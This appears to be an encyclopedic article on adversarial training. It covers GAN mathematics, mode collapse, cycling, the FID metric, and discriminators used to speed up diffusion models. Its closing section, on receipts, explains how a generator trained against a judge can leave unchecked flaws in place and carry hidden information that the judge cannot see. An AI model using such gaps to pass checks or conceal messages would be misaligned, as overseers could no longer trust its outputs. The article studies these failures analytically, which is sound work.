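# Adversarial training of machine learning systems and its safety implications

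## What it means to train one system against another

Adversarial training is a family of machine learning methods in which a system learns against an opponent. The opponent may be a second system in training or a search for inputs that the first system gets wrong, and as each side improves, the other's task becomes harder. Engineers have used the idea to generate realistic images, make image classifiers harder to fool, build programs that beat the best earlier chess and Go engines, and find requests that make a chatbot misbehave before users find them. AI safety researchers are interested in it partly because it can find failures that nobody thought to list. Some also worry that a system trained for long against a judge may mainly have learned how to get past that judge.

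### Models, losses and gradient descent

In machine learning, a model is a function that computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network is a model with a great many parameters arranged in layers. Training is the search for good parameter values, which are usually scored by a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from what the designer wanted.

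A model with a single parameter, w, can show how gradient descent works. The model computes output = w × input, w starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The model outputs 2, so its squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. Gradient descent changes w by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. After enough repetitions, w settles at 3. A real network adjusts all its parameters at once. The list of their slopes is called the gradient, and the standard algorithm for computing it is backpropagation.

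The same calculus also gives the slope of the loss with respect to the *input*. With w at 1, that slope is −8, so a smaller input makes the loss larger. Moving the input from 2 to 1.9, with the model unchanged and the correct answer still 6, raises the loss from 16 to 16.81. Much of adversarial training uses both slopes, going downhill in the parameters to improve a model and uphill in the input to find where it fails.

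*Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes the goal of optimisation, which is to reduce error on the training data, from the goal of deep learning, which is to find a model that also suits data outside the training set. An opponent makes the gap between these goals more serious, because the new data then come from someone who picks them to cause errors.

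### A fixed measure and a learned judge

The formula for squared error is written by the designer before training starts and stays the same throughout. It works well when there is a correct output to compare with, but badly for a task such as producing a convincing photograph of a face. No single face is the right answer, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison with any one photograph would penalise a good picture of somebody else.

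A learned judge replaces the formula with a second model. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known example, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator is updated using the gradient passed back through the discriminator. This gradient indicates how each pixel would have to change for the discriminator to rate the image as more real. Real images never enter the generator's own updates. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, still describes the training signal this way.

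David Lopez-Paz, Léon Bottou and Alec Radford organised a workshop on such methods in December 2016. Their announcement, *Adversarial Training*, says that competition "bypasses the need of loss functions in learning". This is partly right, since nobody has to write down what a good image is, but the discriminator still has a loss of its own. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that this is the standard loss for sorting inputs into two classes, with real images labelled 1 and generated ones labelled 0. The designer's specification therefore depends on a collection of real images and the discriminator's ability to detect differences from them, rather than on a formula. Where the discriminator misses a difference, the generator is under no pressure to remove it. The tutorial acknowledges this limitation, noting that the method inherits the usual failures of supervised learning,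 overfitting and underfitting.

The tutorial also suggests that the discriminator may be better described as a teacher than an adversary. It estimates how much more likely each image is under the real data than under the generator, and the generator has full access to that estimate. The mathematics is the same under either description. A learned judge is an opponent only if training keeps updating it against the outputs it scores. Many developers of language models train a reward model to predict human ratings and then freeze it, so it cannot adapt when the language model finds a weakness in it.

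### Zero-sum games, minimax and equilibrium

When both systems learn, game theory is the right mathematics to use. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Matching pennies is about the simplest example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins both coins if they match, and Odd wins them if they differ. The table gives Even's winnings, and Odd's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

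| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

Any habit that the opponent can predict loses money in this game. Suppose Even shows heads 70% of the time. Odd's best reply is to show tails every time, and Even then loses an average of 0.4 of a penny per round (0.7 × −1 plus 0.3 × +1). If Even shows heads exactly half the time, the average is zero whatever Odd does. Even finds this plan by minimax reasoning, which assumes the most damaging reply to each plan and picks the plan whose worst case is least bad. For a model, the equivalent aim is to minimise over θ the maximum over φ of V(θ, φ), where θ is the model's parameters, φ is the opponent's choices, and V is the model's loss, which equals the opponent's gain.

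If both players show heads half the time, neither can do better by changing alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that in a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, where players can choose randomly, the most one player can guarantee winning on average equals the least the other can guarantee losing. It therefore doesn't matter who commits to a plan first. The theorem does not apply to two neural networks that adjust their parameters in small steps. They may have no stable pair of settings, or the stable pair may depend on which network moves first.

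Even when an equilibrium exists, learning may not reach it. Suppose each player in the penny game switches to the best reply to the other's last move. Even shows heads, Odd answers with tails, Even moves to tails, Odd moves to heads, Even goes back to heads, and the cycle repeats forever, although every switch is an improvement for the player who makes it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* attributes the difficulty to the fact that each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, but each can change only its own. The solution is therefore an equilibrium rather than the minimum of a fixed loss, and the tutorial considers it harder to find. A falling loss curve during training is thus not the sign of progress it would be on a fixed loss, since it may just mean that the opponent has got worse.

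### The main forms

The forms of adversarial training share this structure, more or less loosely, but they produce quite different things.

| Form | The two sides | What each side gains from | What the developer keeps | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and discriminator | A system that produces images or other data; a system that sorts them into real and generated | Generator: the discriminator's mistakes. Discriminator: correct sorting | Usually the generator | New data that resemble real data |
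| Classifier and altered inputs | A classifier; a search over small changes to its inputs | Classifier: right answers on the altered inputs. Search: wrong ones | The classifier | Correct answers when an opponent picks the input |
| Language model and attacker | A language model; people or another model writing prompts for it | Model: replies that are safe and still useful. Attacker: replies that break the rules | The language model, often with the attacks as future tests | Fewer harmful replies in use |
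| Self-play agents | An agent; copies, earlier versions or co-trained rivals of it | Each: winning | The strongest agent | Skill that does not depend on human examples |
| Debaters before a judge | Two systems that argue against each other | Each: the judge's verdict | The debaters, for use with a judge | Helping a person judge answers that are hard to check alone |

Self-play is training in which a system's opponents are copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or rivals trained alongside it. These opponents are usually similar in strength to the system, so the games stay informative, and one game can provide experience from both sides. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way.

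Not every row is strictly zero-sum. A language model that refused every request would defeat every attacker but be useless, so developers also reward it for helpfulness, and the attacker does not lose what the model gains from that reward. The opponents also differ in whether they retain anything between rounds. A discriminator keeps what it has learned, while the search in the second row typically starts again with every input and follows the gradient of the classifier it is attacking.

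### Two meanings of one term

Readers confuse the table's first two rows because the literature calls both "adversarial training". The work on hostile inputs came first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to images that a network misclassifies after changes people can hardly see. They also mixed such images back into the training data. GANs followed in June 2014. In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used "adversarial training" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to mean training on altered inputs, and introduced a way to generate those inputs quickly enough to refresh them continually.

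Ian Goodfellow is an author of all three papers, which probably added to the confusion. By the end of 2014, the mix-up was common enough that Goodfellow and colleagues included a paragraph in the published GAN paper explaining that adversarial examples are an analysis tool and "not a mechanism for training a generative model". Two years later, Lopez-Paz and colleagues defined adversarial training as machines learning together by pursuing competing goals, and gave GANs as the example. They also listed attacks based on altered inputs among the workshop's topics.

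*Adversarial Training* (Burst, 2019), an overview for language researchers, separates "injecting adversarial examples" from "min-max optimization". The distinction is sound, but the labels are confusing because training on altered inputs is also a min-max problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as one, in which an inner search tries to maximize the loss within a set of permitted changes and the outer training adjusts the classifier to reduce that worst-case loss.

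The two are easier to tell apart by which system is kept after training. GAN training keeps the system that learns to fool the other, while training on hostile inputs keeps the one that learns to resist them. Safety researchers mostly use "adversarial training" in the second sense. For example, several posts under the *Adversarial Training* tag on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, cover a classifier for descriptions of injury and training for very high reliability. The concern that systems will learn to get past a judge is closer to GAN training.

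The idea is older than either meaning. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, dates programs that learn by playing themselves to 1959, and argues that his own 1990 work already had one network raising the error that another lowered. He is claiming priority, and the GAN paper describes his related 1991 method as an optimisation problem rather than a minimax game, which he disputes. Whoever deserves the credit for GANs, his description of the 1990 design shows two networks with opposed objectives.

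### What a win shows, and who can check it

That 1990 design also shows how a network can keep winning without learning anything. One network chose actions, a second predicted their consequences, and the first earned reward whenever the second was wrong. This was meant to make the first network seek out situations with something to learn. But Schmidhuber explains that an agent built this way can get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, because the noise is unpredictable and the agent keeps earning reward while learning nothing. His 1991 remedy was to reward the predictor's improvement instead of its errors. According to him, GANs avoid this problem because whether an image belongs to the training set has a definite answer.

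In any form of adversarial training, the significance of beating an opponent depends on the opponent's strength and the rules it had to follow. Mądry and colleagues are careful about both. If a classifier's loss is small for every permitted change to an input, then no permitted change will fool it, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the permitted set. It also requires the loss to be small in the true worst case, and they concede that one can never be certain a given attack has found that case. A classifier may therefore withstand an attack only because the attack's search was weak.

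The forms of adversarial training also differ greatly in how their results can be checked. In Go, the rules determine who won. When an input is altered, the original label still applies, because a slightly changed photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Generated images have no correct answer to check against. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reported that people generally regarded GAN images as better than those of rival methods, but added that this was "a subjective opinion, not an empirical fact", since no good numerical measure of image quality existed at the time. The discriminator is a poor substitute for such a measure, because its approval is not reliable evidence of what a person would see. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in the GAN paper that adversarial examples prove a network can confidently recognise a class in an image with none of the features a person would look for, which they raised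 as a possible source of inefficiency in training.

Automated attacks on language models produce so many replies that another model often judges which ones are harmful, and that model makes errors of its own. In debate, the judge is a person. But the debaters are trained to win the judge's verdict, so if a certain kind of bad argument tends to persuade the judge, training will reward that argument, and the mistake will not be visible in the verdicts.

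## Training a generator against a discriminator

GANs are unusual among forms of adversarial training because we know exactly what a generator would learn from a perfect opponent. Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014 that a generator that does as well as possible against an ideal discriminator matches the distribution of the real data exactly. Discriminators in practice are not ideal, and much of the later research has dealt with the consequences.

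### One round of training

In the usual notation, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an image x is real, and G(z) is the generator's image for a list of random numbers z, the noise. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise lists and run the generator on them to produce a batch of images.
2. Draw the same number of real images from the training set.
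3. Run the discriminator on both batches, then change its parameters by a small gradient step so that it rates the real images higher and the generated ones lower.
4. Draw fresh noise, generate new images and pass them through the updated discriminator.
5. Hold the discriminator fixed and change the generator's parameters by a small gradient step so that its images get higher ratings.

Training repeats this round many thousands of times. The designer can update the discriminator k times for each generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1 because it took the least computation. Their theory assumes the discriminator is optimal in every round, but training it that far each time would take too long, and it would overfit on a limited set of real images.

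Both updates act on a single number, the value:

V(D, G) = average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over noise

The discriminator is trained to increase V and the generator to decrease it. Neither logarithm can exceed zero, so V is at most 0, which it reaches when the discriminator rates every real image 1 and every generated image 0. If the discriminator always outputs 0.5, V is 2 × ln 0.5, or −1.386.

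### What an ideal discriminator computes

An image with probability p in the real data and probability q under the generator contributes p ln D + q ln(1 − D) to the value, where D is the discriminator's output for that image. The slope of this expression with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at D = p/(p + q), where the expression is highest. The best discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for an image that is equally likely from either source, and a number near 1 for an image that is much more likely in the real data than under the generator.

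Putting this discriminator back into the value shows what the generator is then minimising. Write m for the average of the two distributions, (p + q)/2. The value becomes

V = −ln 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −ln 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖m), is the average of ln(p/m) over data drawn from p, and it grows as m describes that data less accurately. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, is the mean of the two KL terms. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, when they do not overlap. Against an ideal discriminator, the generator can therefore reach the minimum of −ln 4, about −1.386, only by reproducing the real distribution exactly.

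In an example with only two possible outputs, A and B, the real data contain both equally often, but the generator produces A far too often.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generator, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ideal discriminator, p/(p + q) | 0.357 | 0.833 |

The value is 0.5 ln 0.357 + 0.5 ln 0.833 + 0.9 ln 0.643 + 0.1 ln 0.167 = −1.183. This is 0.203 above the minimum, and the divergence is half that difference, about 0.102 nats (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The generator's loss is −0.442 when it produces A and −1.792 when it produces B, so a small gradient step correctly moves it towards B. Once the generator reaches (0.5, 0.5), the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for both, so A and B give the same loss and the generator's gradient is zero.

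Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to the real distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the updates adjust the generator's probabilities directly. Neither condition holds in practice. The discriminator takes only one or a few steps per round, and the updates change network parameters, which affect the probabilities of a vast number of images at once. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer applies, and rely instead on the good record of neural networks elsewhere.

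### When the discriminator wins too easily

Early in training, the generator's images look nothing like the real ones, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. This leaves the generator with almost no gradient when it has the most to learn. A discriminator typically computes a raw score and converts it to a rating between 0 and 1. If it rates a generated image 0.01, the slope of ln(1 − D) with respect to the raw score is only −0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested having the generator maximise ln D(G(z)) instead. At the same rating, the slope of this "non-saturating" loss is 0.99, roughly a hundred times steeper, and the equilibrium is unchanged.

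The symptom is that the discriminator's loss falls to nearly zero while the generated images stop improving. The changed loss does not fully fix the problem. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, describes training that still oscillates. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou showed that a poor generator at the start of training is not the only cause. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even after 25 passes, when the images already looked very good.

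A generator may turn 64 random numbers into the 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256 image, so its outputs form a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Real photographs probably lie on another thin sheet. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any stretch, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly. Its output can be constant on each sheet, which gives the generator no gradient to follow. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at ln 2 however close together the sheets lie. A discriminator's success is therefore poor evidence that the images look wrong to people, since it may depend on differences that nobody would notice.

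*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far apart two distributions are even when they do not overlap. It is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. In the paper's example, the real data lie along a vertical line and the generator's outputs lie along a parallel line at a distance θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 at both θ = 1 and θ = 0.01, then drops to zero at θ = 0. Its gradient is zero whenever the lines are apart, so it cannot guide the generator toward the data. The earth mover's distance equals θ, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other.

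A "critic" replaces the discriminator to estimate this distance. It outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and is trained to widen the gap between its average score on real images and its average score on generated ones. For this gap to estimate the distance, the scores of any two images must differ by no more than the distance between those images. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update, and enforced the restriction by clipping every critic parameter to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each critic update. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce it, but their method produced a loss that fell as the images improved, which an ordinary GAN does not provide.

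Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushed the critic towards very simple functions. They dropped it and added a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

10 × (size of the critic's slope − 1)²

Gulrajani and colleagues measured the discriminator's slope at random points on straight lines between real and generated images. They then trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both the standard GAN loss and their own penalised loss. They measured success by the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier recognises each image confidently and the images vary in kind. With a threshold of 5, both losses succeeded on 42 designs, the penalised loss alone on another 147, and the standard loss alone on none. They warn that they chose the range of designs to show where their method works, so the margin would probably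 be smaller for other designs.

### Mode collapse

The A and B example also shows how a generator can improve its loss while getting worse. Suppose the discriminator's outputs stay at 0.357 for A and 0.833 for B, and the generator minimizes its loss fully instead of taking a small step. It then produces B every time. Its average loss falls from −0.577 to −1.792, but its divergence from the real data more than doubles, from 0.102 to 0.216 nats. An ideal discriminator would now output 1 for A and 0.333 for B, and the generator would then minimize its loss by producing only A.

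With images, the same thing leads to a generator that produces only a few kinds of picture. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014 as "the Helvetica scenario". It is now usually called mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained an ordinary GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator settled on one cluster until the discriminator learned to reject it, then moved on to another. This cycle kept repeating, and the generator never covered all eight clusters at once.

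Looking at generated pictures is a bad way to detect missing kinds of image. Metz and colleagues point out that a viewer who inspects a few dozen samples cannot notice that some kinds are missing when the data contain hundreds. Dropping the rare kinds can also make the samples look better, since the generator then uses all its capacity on the typical ones. *VEEGAN* (2017) reports that, on a similar ring of eight clusters, 99.3% of an ordinary GAN's samples counted as high quality, but nearly all of them came from a single cluster.

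Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a test based on the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of roughly √N will probably contain a duplicate. They generated batches of faces, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye. Batches of about 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the generator could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. The nearest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates, so the generator had not simply memorised its training set. For a GAN trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, batches of only 50 cars or 50 frogs contained near-duplicates at least half the time.

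The test followed up a theoretical result that a discriminator of limited size can fail to distinguish the real distribution from a generator with a fairly small number of distinct outputs, not much more than proportional to the discriminator's size. Such a generator can do nearly as well as possible in the adversarial game without having learned the data. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator and changed nothing else, the variety of generated faces grew roughly in proportion to its size, then levelled off. They called this a crude first test, but the result fits the theory, since the generator learned as much variety as the discriminator could check for.

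Remedies change the generator's training to encourage more varied output. Metz and colleagues calculated the generator's loss against the discriminator as it would be several updates later, so that the loss for moving into one cluster already reflected the discriminator's response. They tested this "unrolling" on images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the average number of combinations produced rose from about 31 without unrolling to 327 with ten steps. In the *VEEGAN* comparison, however, the unrolled GAN ran orders of magnitude slower than the other methods. It found 7.6 of the 8 clusters on average, but only 36% of its samples were of high quality.

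Another remedy, which takes less computation, changes what the discriminator compares. In *The relativistic discriminator*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) had it estimate whether a given real image is more realistic than a random generated one, instead of rating each image alone. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain that when one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can succeed by moving every output just across it at the same place. Pairing each generated image with a real one in effect puts a boundary around every real image. On the three-digit test, a generator trained with a standard loss produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image, while one with the same network and penalties but the paired loss produced all of them.

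### Cycling

The generator in the ring experiment also never settled. Even the simplest possible game shows why gradient steps can have this effect. Let f(x, y) = xy, where one player controls x and tries to lower f while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of f with respect to x is y, and with respect to y it is x, so with steps of size 0.1 taken at the same moment the new positions are

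x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x

Squaring these and adding them gives 1.01 × (x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. After 100 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times and are 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps only slow the spiral, and 1,000 steps of size 0.01 still leave the players 5% further out. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the process diverges for any step size and any starting point except the equilibrium.

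Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin showed in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) that a minimal GAN behaves the same way. Every real data point is 0, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero with an adjustable slope. While the generator is away from 0, the discriminator steepens its slope, which pushes the generator back toward 0. But the slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots and the process repeats on the other side. Updating the two networks in turn rather than simultaneously stops the outward drift, but they still circle indefinitely.

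When a full-sized GAN cycles, its losses swing without settling and the kind of sample it produces changes from one checkpoint to the next. Metz and colleagues saw a digit generator produce a series of digit-like blobs, one shape at a time. The samples from any single checkpoint may look fine, but a designer can see the cycling by generating images from the same noise at regular intervals during training.

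One remedy is for each player to use the previous gradient to predict the next one. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that these "optimistic" updates converge in games of the xy type. With a step size of 0.1, 100 updates reduce the players' distance from the equilibrium to about 0.61 of its starting value.

Another remedy penalises the discriminator for having any slope at the images it sees. In the xy game, this means subtracting y²/2 from what the y player maximises. Play that starts at (1, 0) is then less than 1% of its original distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps. Mescheder and colleagues proved that zero-centred penalties like this make their minimal GAN converge locally, that is, when training starts close enough to the equilibrium. They also found that Wasserstein GANs with a fixed number of critic updates do not always converge, with or without the gradient penalty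 of Gulrajani and colleagues. That penalty favours a slope of 1 even when the generator matches the data, which pushes the generator away from the match.

Using different learning rates for the two networks has had more mixed results. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proves that this leads to a local equilibrium, but Mescheder and colleagues found that it did not help the minimal GAN, which violates an assumption of the proof. Even at a local equilibrium, a generator can have badly collapsed modes.

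### Measuring a finished generator

Since neither loss says how good the images are, developers need a separate measure. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues fitted a smooth density around the generated samples and calculated how probable it made unseen real images, while admitting that the method works badly for data with as many dimensions as images have. The usual measure since then has been the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* introduced. It runs tens of thousands of generated images, typically 50,000, through Inception, an image classifier, and records 2,048 internal features of each. The same features for real images give a second cloud of points, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two clouds:

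FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value is better, and zero means the two clouds have the same mean and covariance.

FID's main weakness is that it can give the same score to a generator that lacks variety and one that produces the wrong thing. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.25, and so does one with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.5.

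Precision and recall measure these faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real ones in the feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. The collapsed GAN in the *VEEGAN* test would have nearly perfect precision and a recall of about one in eight. But Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that outliers distort both measures and that the measures can fail to score two identical distributions as identical. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) found that with many features, two generators equally far from the real data can get very different scores. *Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on the available measures of fidelity and diversity and found that every measure failed many of them.

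Another problem with FID is that developers have optimised for it for years. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, used it as a training loss. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their generator reached an FID of 0.72, while real photographs held back from the reference set score 1.68. By this measure the generated images are better than real ones, yet people can still easily tell them apart. Yang and colleagues therefore propose averaging over six feature extractors and scaling the result so that real photographs score 1. Their best model scores 1.89, which is still clearly worse than real photographs.

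FID can also fail to track image quality. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes changes to a text-to-image model that improve individual pictures but worsen FID, such as a setting that ties each picture more closely to its prompt. A GAN can also gain an unfair advantage on FID when its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet, as Inception was. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that features of that classifier then leak into the generator and lower its FID without improving its results in tests with human viewers. None of these measures involves a person looking at the images, so separate experiments are needed to measure how well people can spot a generated face.

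### R3GAN and its rivals

StyleGAN, a family of models from Nvidia best known for generating faces, was the standard GAN for several years. An ordinary generator receives noise only at its first layer. StyleGAN first passes the noise through a small "mapping network" and feeds the result into every layer, where it controls the style of the image, from overall pose down to skin texture. More noise added at each layer varies details such as stray hairs. The second version, StyleGAN2, added several techniques to keep training stable and the output varied.

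Huang and colleagues tested how much of this was necessary by removing all of it from StyleGAN2. In short training runs on a set of face photographs, FID worsened from 7.52 to 12.46. They then combined Jolicoeur-Martineau's paired loss with zero-centred penalties on both real and generated images, which lowered FID only to 11.65. Replacing the decade-old network layers with modern ones lowered it to 7.05, better than the full StyleGAN2. Most of the recovery therefore came from the architecture, though Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss made training stable enough to modernise it. Both penalties were needed, because training with a penalty on real images alone soon diverged in their three-digit test.

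They named the result R3GAN. Fully trained, it reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, against StyleGAN2's 3.78, and a recall of 0.49 against 0.43. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored an FID of 2.09 with a single pass through the network, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23 with 79 passes. Its recall there was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 or so of many diffusion models, so it still loses some variety. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to synthesise images of embryos, for which few real examples are available.

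*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) used the transformer architecture, which also underlies language models, to improve the FID for one-pass generation on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels from 3.43 to 2.18. Training took only 60 passes through the data. By May 2026, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) had reached 1.29 with a different one-pass method, so GANs are competitive on this test but do not lead it. It is hard to say how much the gap matters, because 1.29 is already below the score of real photographs.

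### Discriminators that speed up diffusion models

Most image generators now use diffusion. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and each step needs a full pass through a large network. Training is stable because every step has a known target, but generation is slow. Developers have therefore returned to using discriminators, this time to reduce the number of steps. A "student" model learns to produce in one to four steps what a "teacher" diffusion model produces in dozens, and a discriminator compares the student's images with real ones or with the teacher's. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey, lists versions of this adversarial distillation for still images, for sharpening low-quality photographs and for generating video in a single step.

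*NitroFusion2* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The student turns noise into an image x̂ in one pass. The method then mixes fresh noise ε into both x̂ and a reference image x, in the same proportion t, so that the reference becomes (1 − t)x + tε. A discriminator learns to tell the two noisy images apart, using the value function of 2014, and the student learns to raise the discriminator's rating of its image. The discriminator is mostly a frozen copy of a diffusion model, which already represents in detail what images look like at every noise level, with small trainable parts attached. The added noise probably also helps with the problem that Arjovsky and Bottou identified, because it spreads out the distributions of generated and reference images until they overlap. Mescheder and colleagues found that noise of this kind makes GAN training converge locally.

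The designer must also choose which data to give the discriminator as real examples. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) trains a two-step student using images from an eight-step teacher instead of photographs. This gives the student a target closer to what it can already produce, but the discriminator is not trained to penalize flaws that the teacher's images share.

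A student model judged against real images can in principle outperform its teacher. In *AdvDMD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the discriminator as a reward model and kept training it so that it could adapt as the student changed. Their four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 beat the original 40-step model on DPG-Bench, a test of how faithfully images follow long prompts.

The main alternative is score distillation. A score is the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable. The method uses one diffusion network to estimate the score under the teacher's distribution and another to estimate it under the student's, then moves the student along the difference. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) points out that a discriminator estimates the same difference indirectly, and combines the two methods. If p is the density of real images and q is the student's,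 the ideal discriminator is D = p/(p + q). Then ln(D/(1 − D)) = ln p − ln q, whose gradient is the real score minus the student's.

Yang and colleagues achieved the speed-up without a discriminator. By training a multi-step diffusion model on the Fréchet distance alone, they lowered the FID of its one-step images from about 300 to 0.72. But their comparison with real photographs showed that a generator can exploit a fixed measure. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this "Fréchet hacking" and counters it by also training the feature extractor, so that it keeps finding differences that the fixed extractors miss. The resulting generators did better even on feature extractors that weren't used in training.

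## Judging outputs that were trained to pass a judge

Flaws that a discriminator misses stay in the generator's output, and a person who looks at that output may miss them too. Similarly, a language model trained on human ratings can keep giving false answers of the kind its raters missed, and readers may also miss them.

### One feature the judge checks and one it ignores

Suppose a generator makes pictures of shop receipts. Each receipt has a feature a, which is 1 if it is printed and 0 if it is handwritten, and a feature b, which is 1 if the prices add up to the total and 0 if they don't. Half of real receipts are printed, and the prices add up on every real receipt. The judge can tell print from handwriting but cannot add.

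When half the receipts the judge sees come from the generator, the judge can do no better than rate every receipt 0.5. The value of the game is then −1.386, the lowest the generator can reach. Let r be the share of generated receipts that add up. The value is the same for every r from 0 to 1, so its slope with respect to r is zero and the judge has no influence on whether generated receipts add up.

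Any other pressure on the generator, however weak, therefore determines whether the totals are correct. Producing correct sums probably takes up some of the network's capacity, which can be represented by a penalty of 0.01r. The generator now minimises −1.386 + 0.01r and ends at r = 0, with every total wrong and the ratings unchanged. A judge that could add would spot every fake, but checking only a few of the sums might not be enough. If the judge caught one wrong total in 200 and the generator's penalty for each catch was 1, the average penalty for a wrong total would be 0.005, still less than the 0.01 penalty for a correct one.

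A generator adapted from a program that already adds correctly might instead keep r at 1, and its receipts would be as good as real ones. If the training loss rewarded the generator for letting a second network work out whether the customer paid in cash, the generator could make the total correct for cash and wrong for card, and the receipts would carry hidden information. The judge rates sound receipts, faulty receipts and receipts with a hidden message exactly alike, so a developer cannot use its ratings to find out which kind the generator is making.

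Most outputs are judged by a discriminator during training and by a person afterwards. The two miss different flaws, and the most worrying flaws are those that both miss. A person may notice an extra tooth in a face that the discriminator accepted. Conversely, Arjovsky and Bottou's newly trained discriminators rejected images that looked very good to people.

### Can people tell generated faces from photographs?

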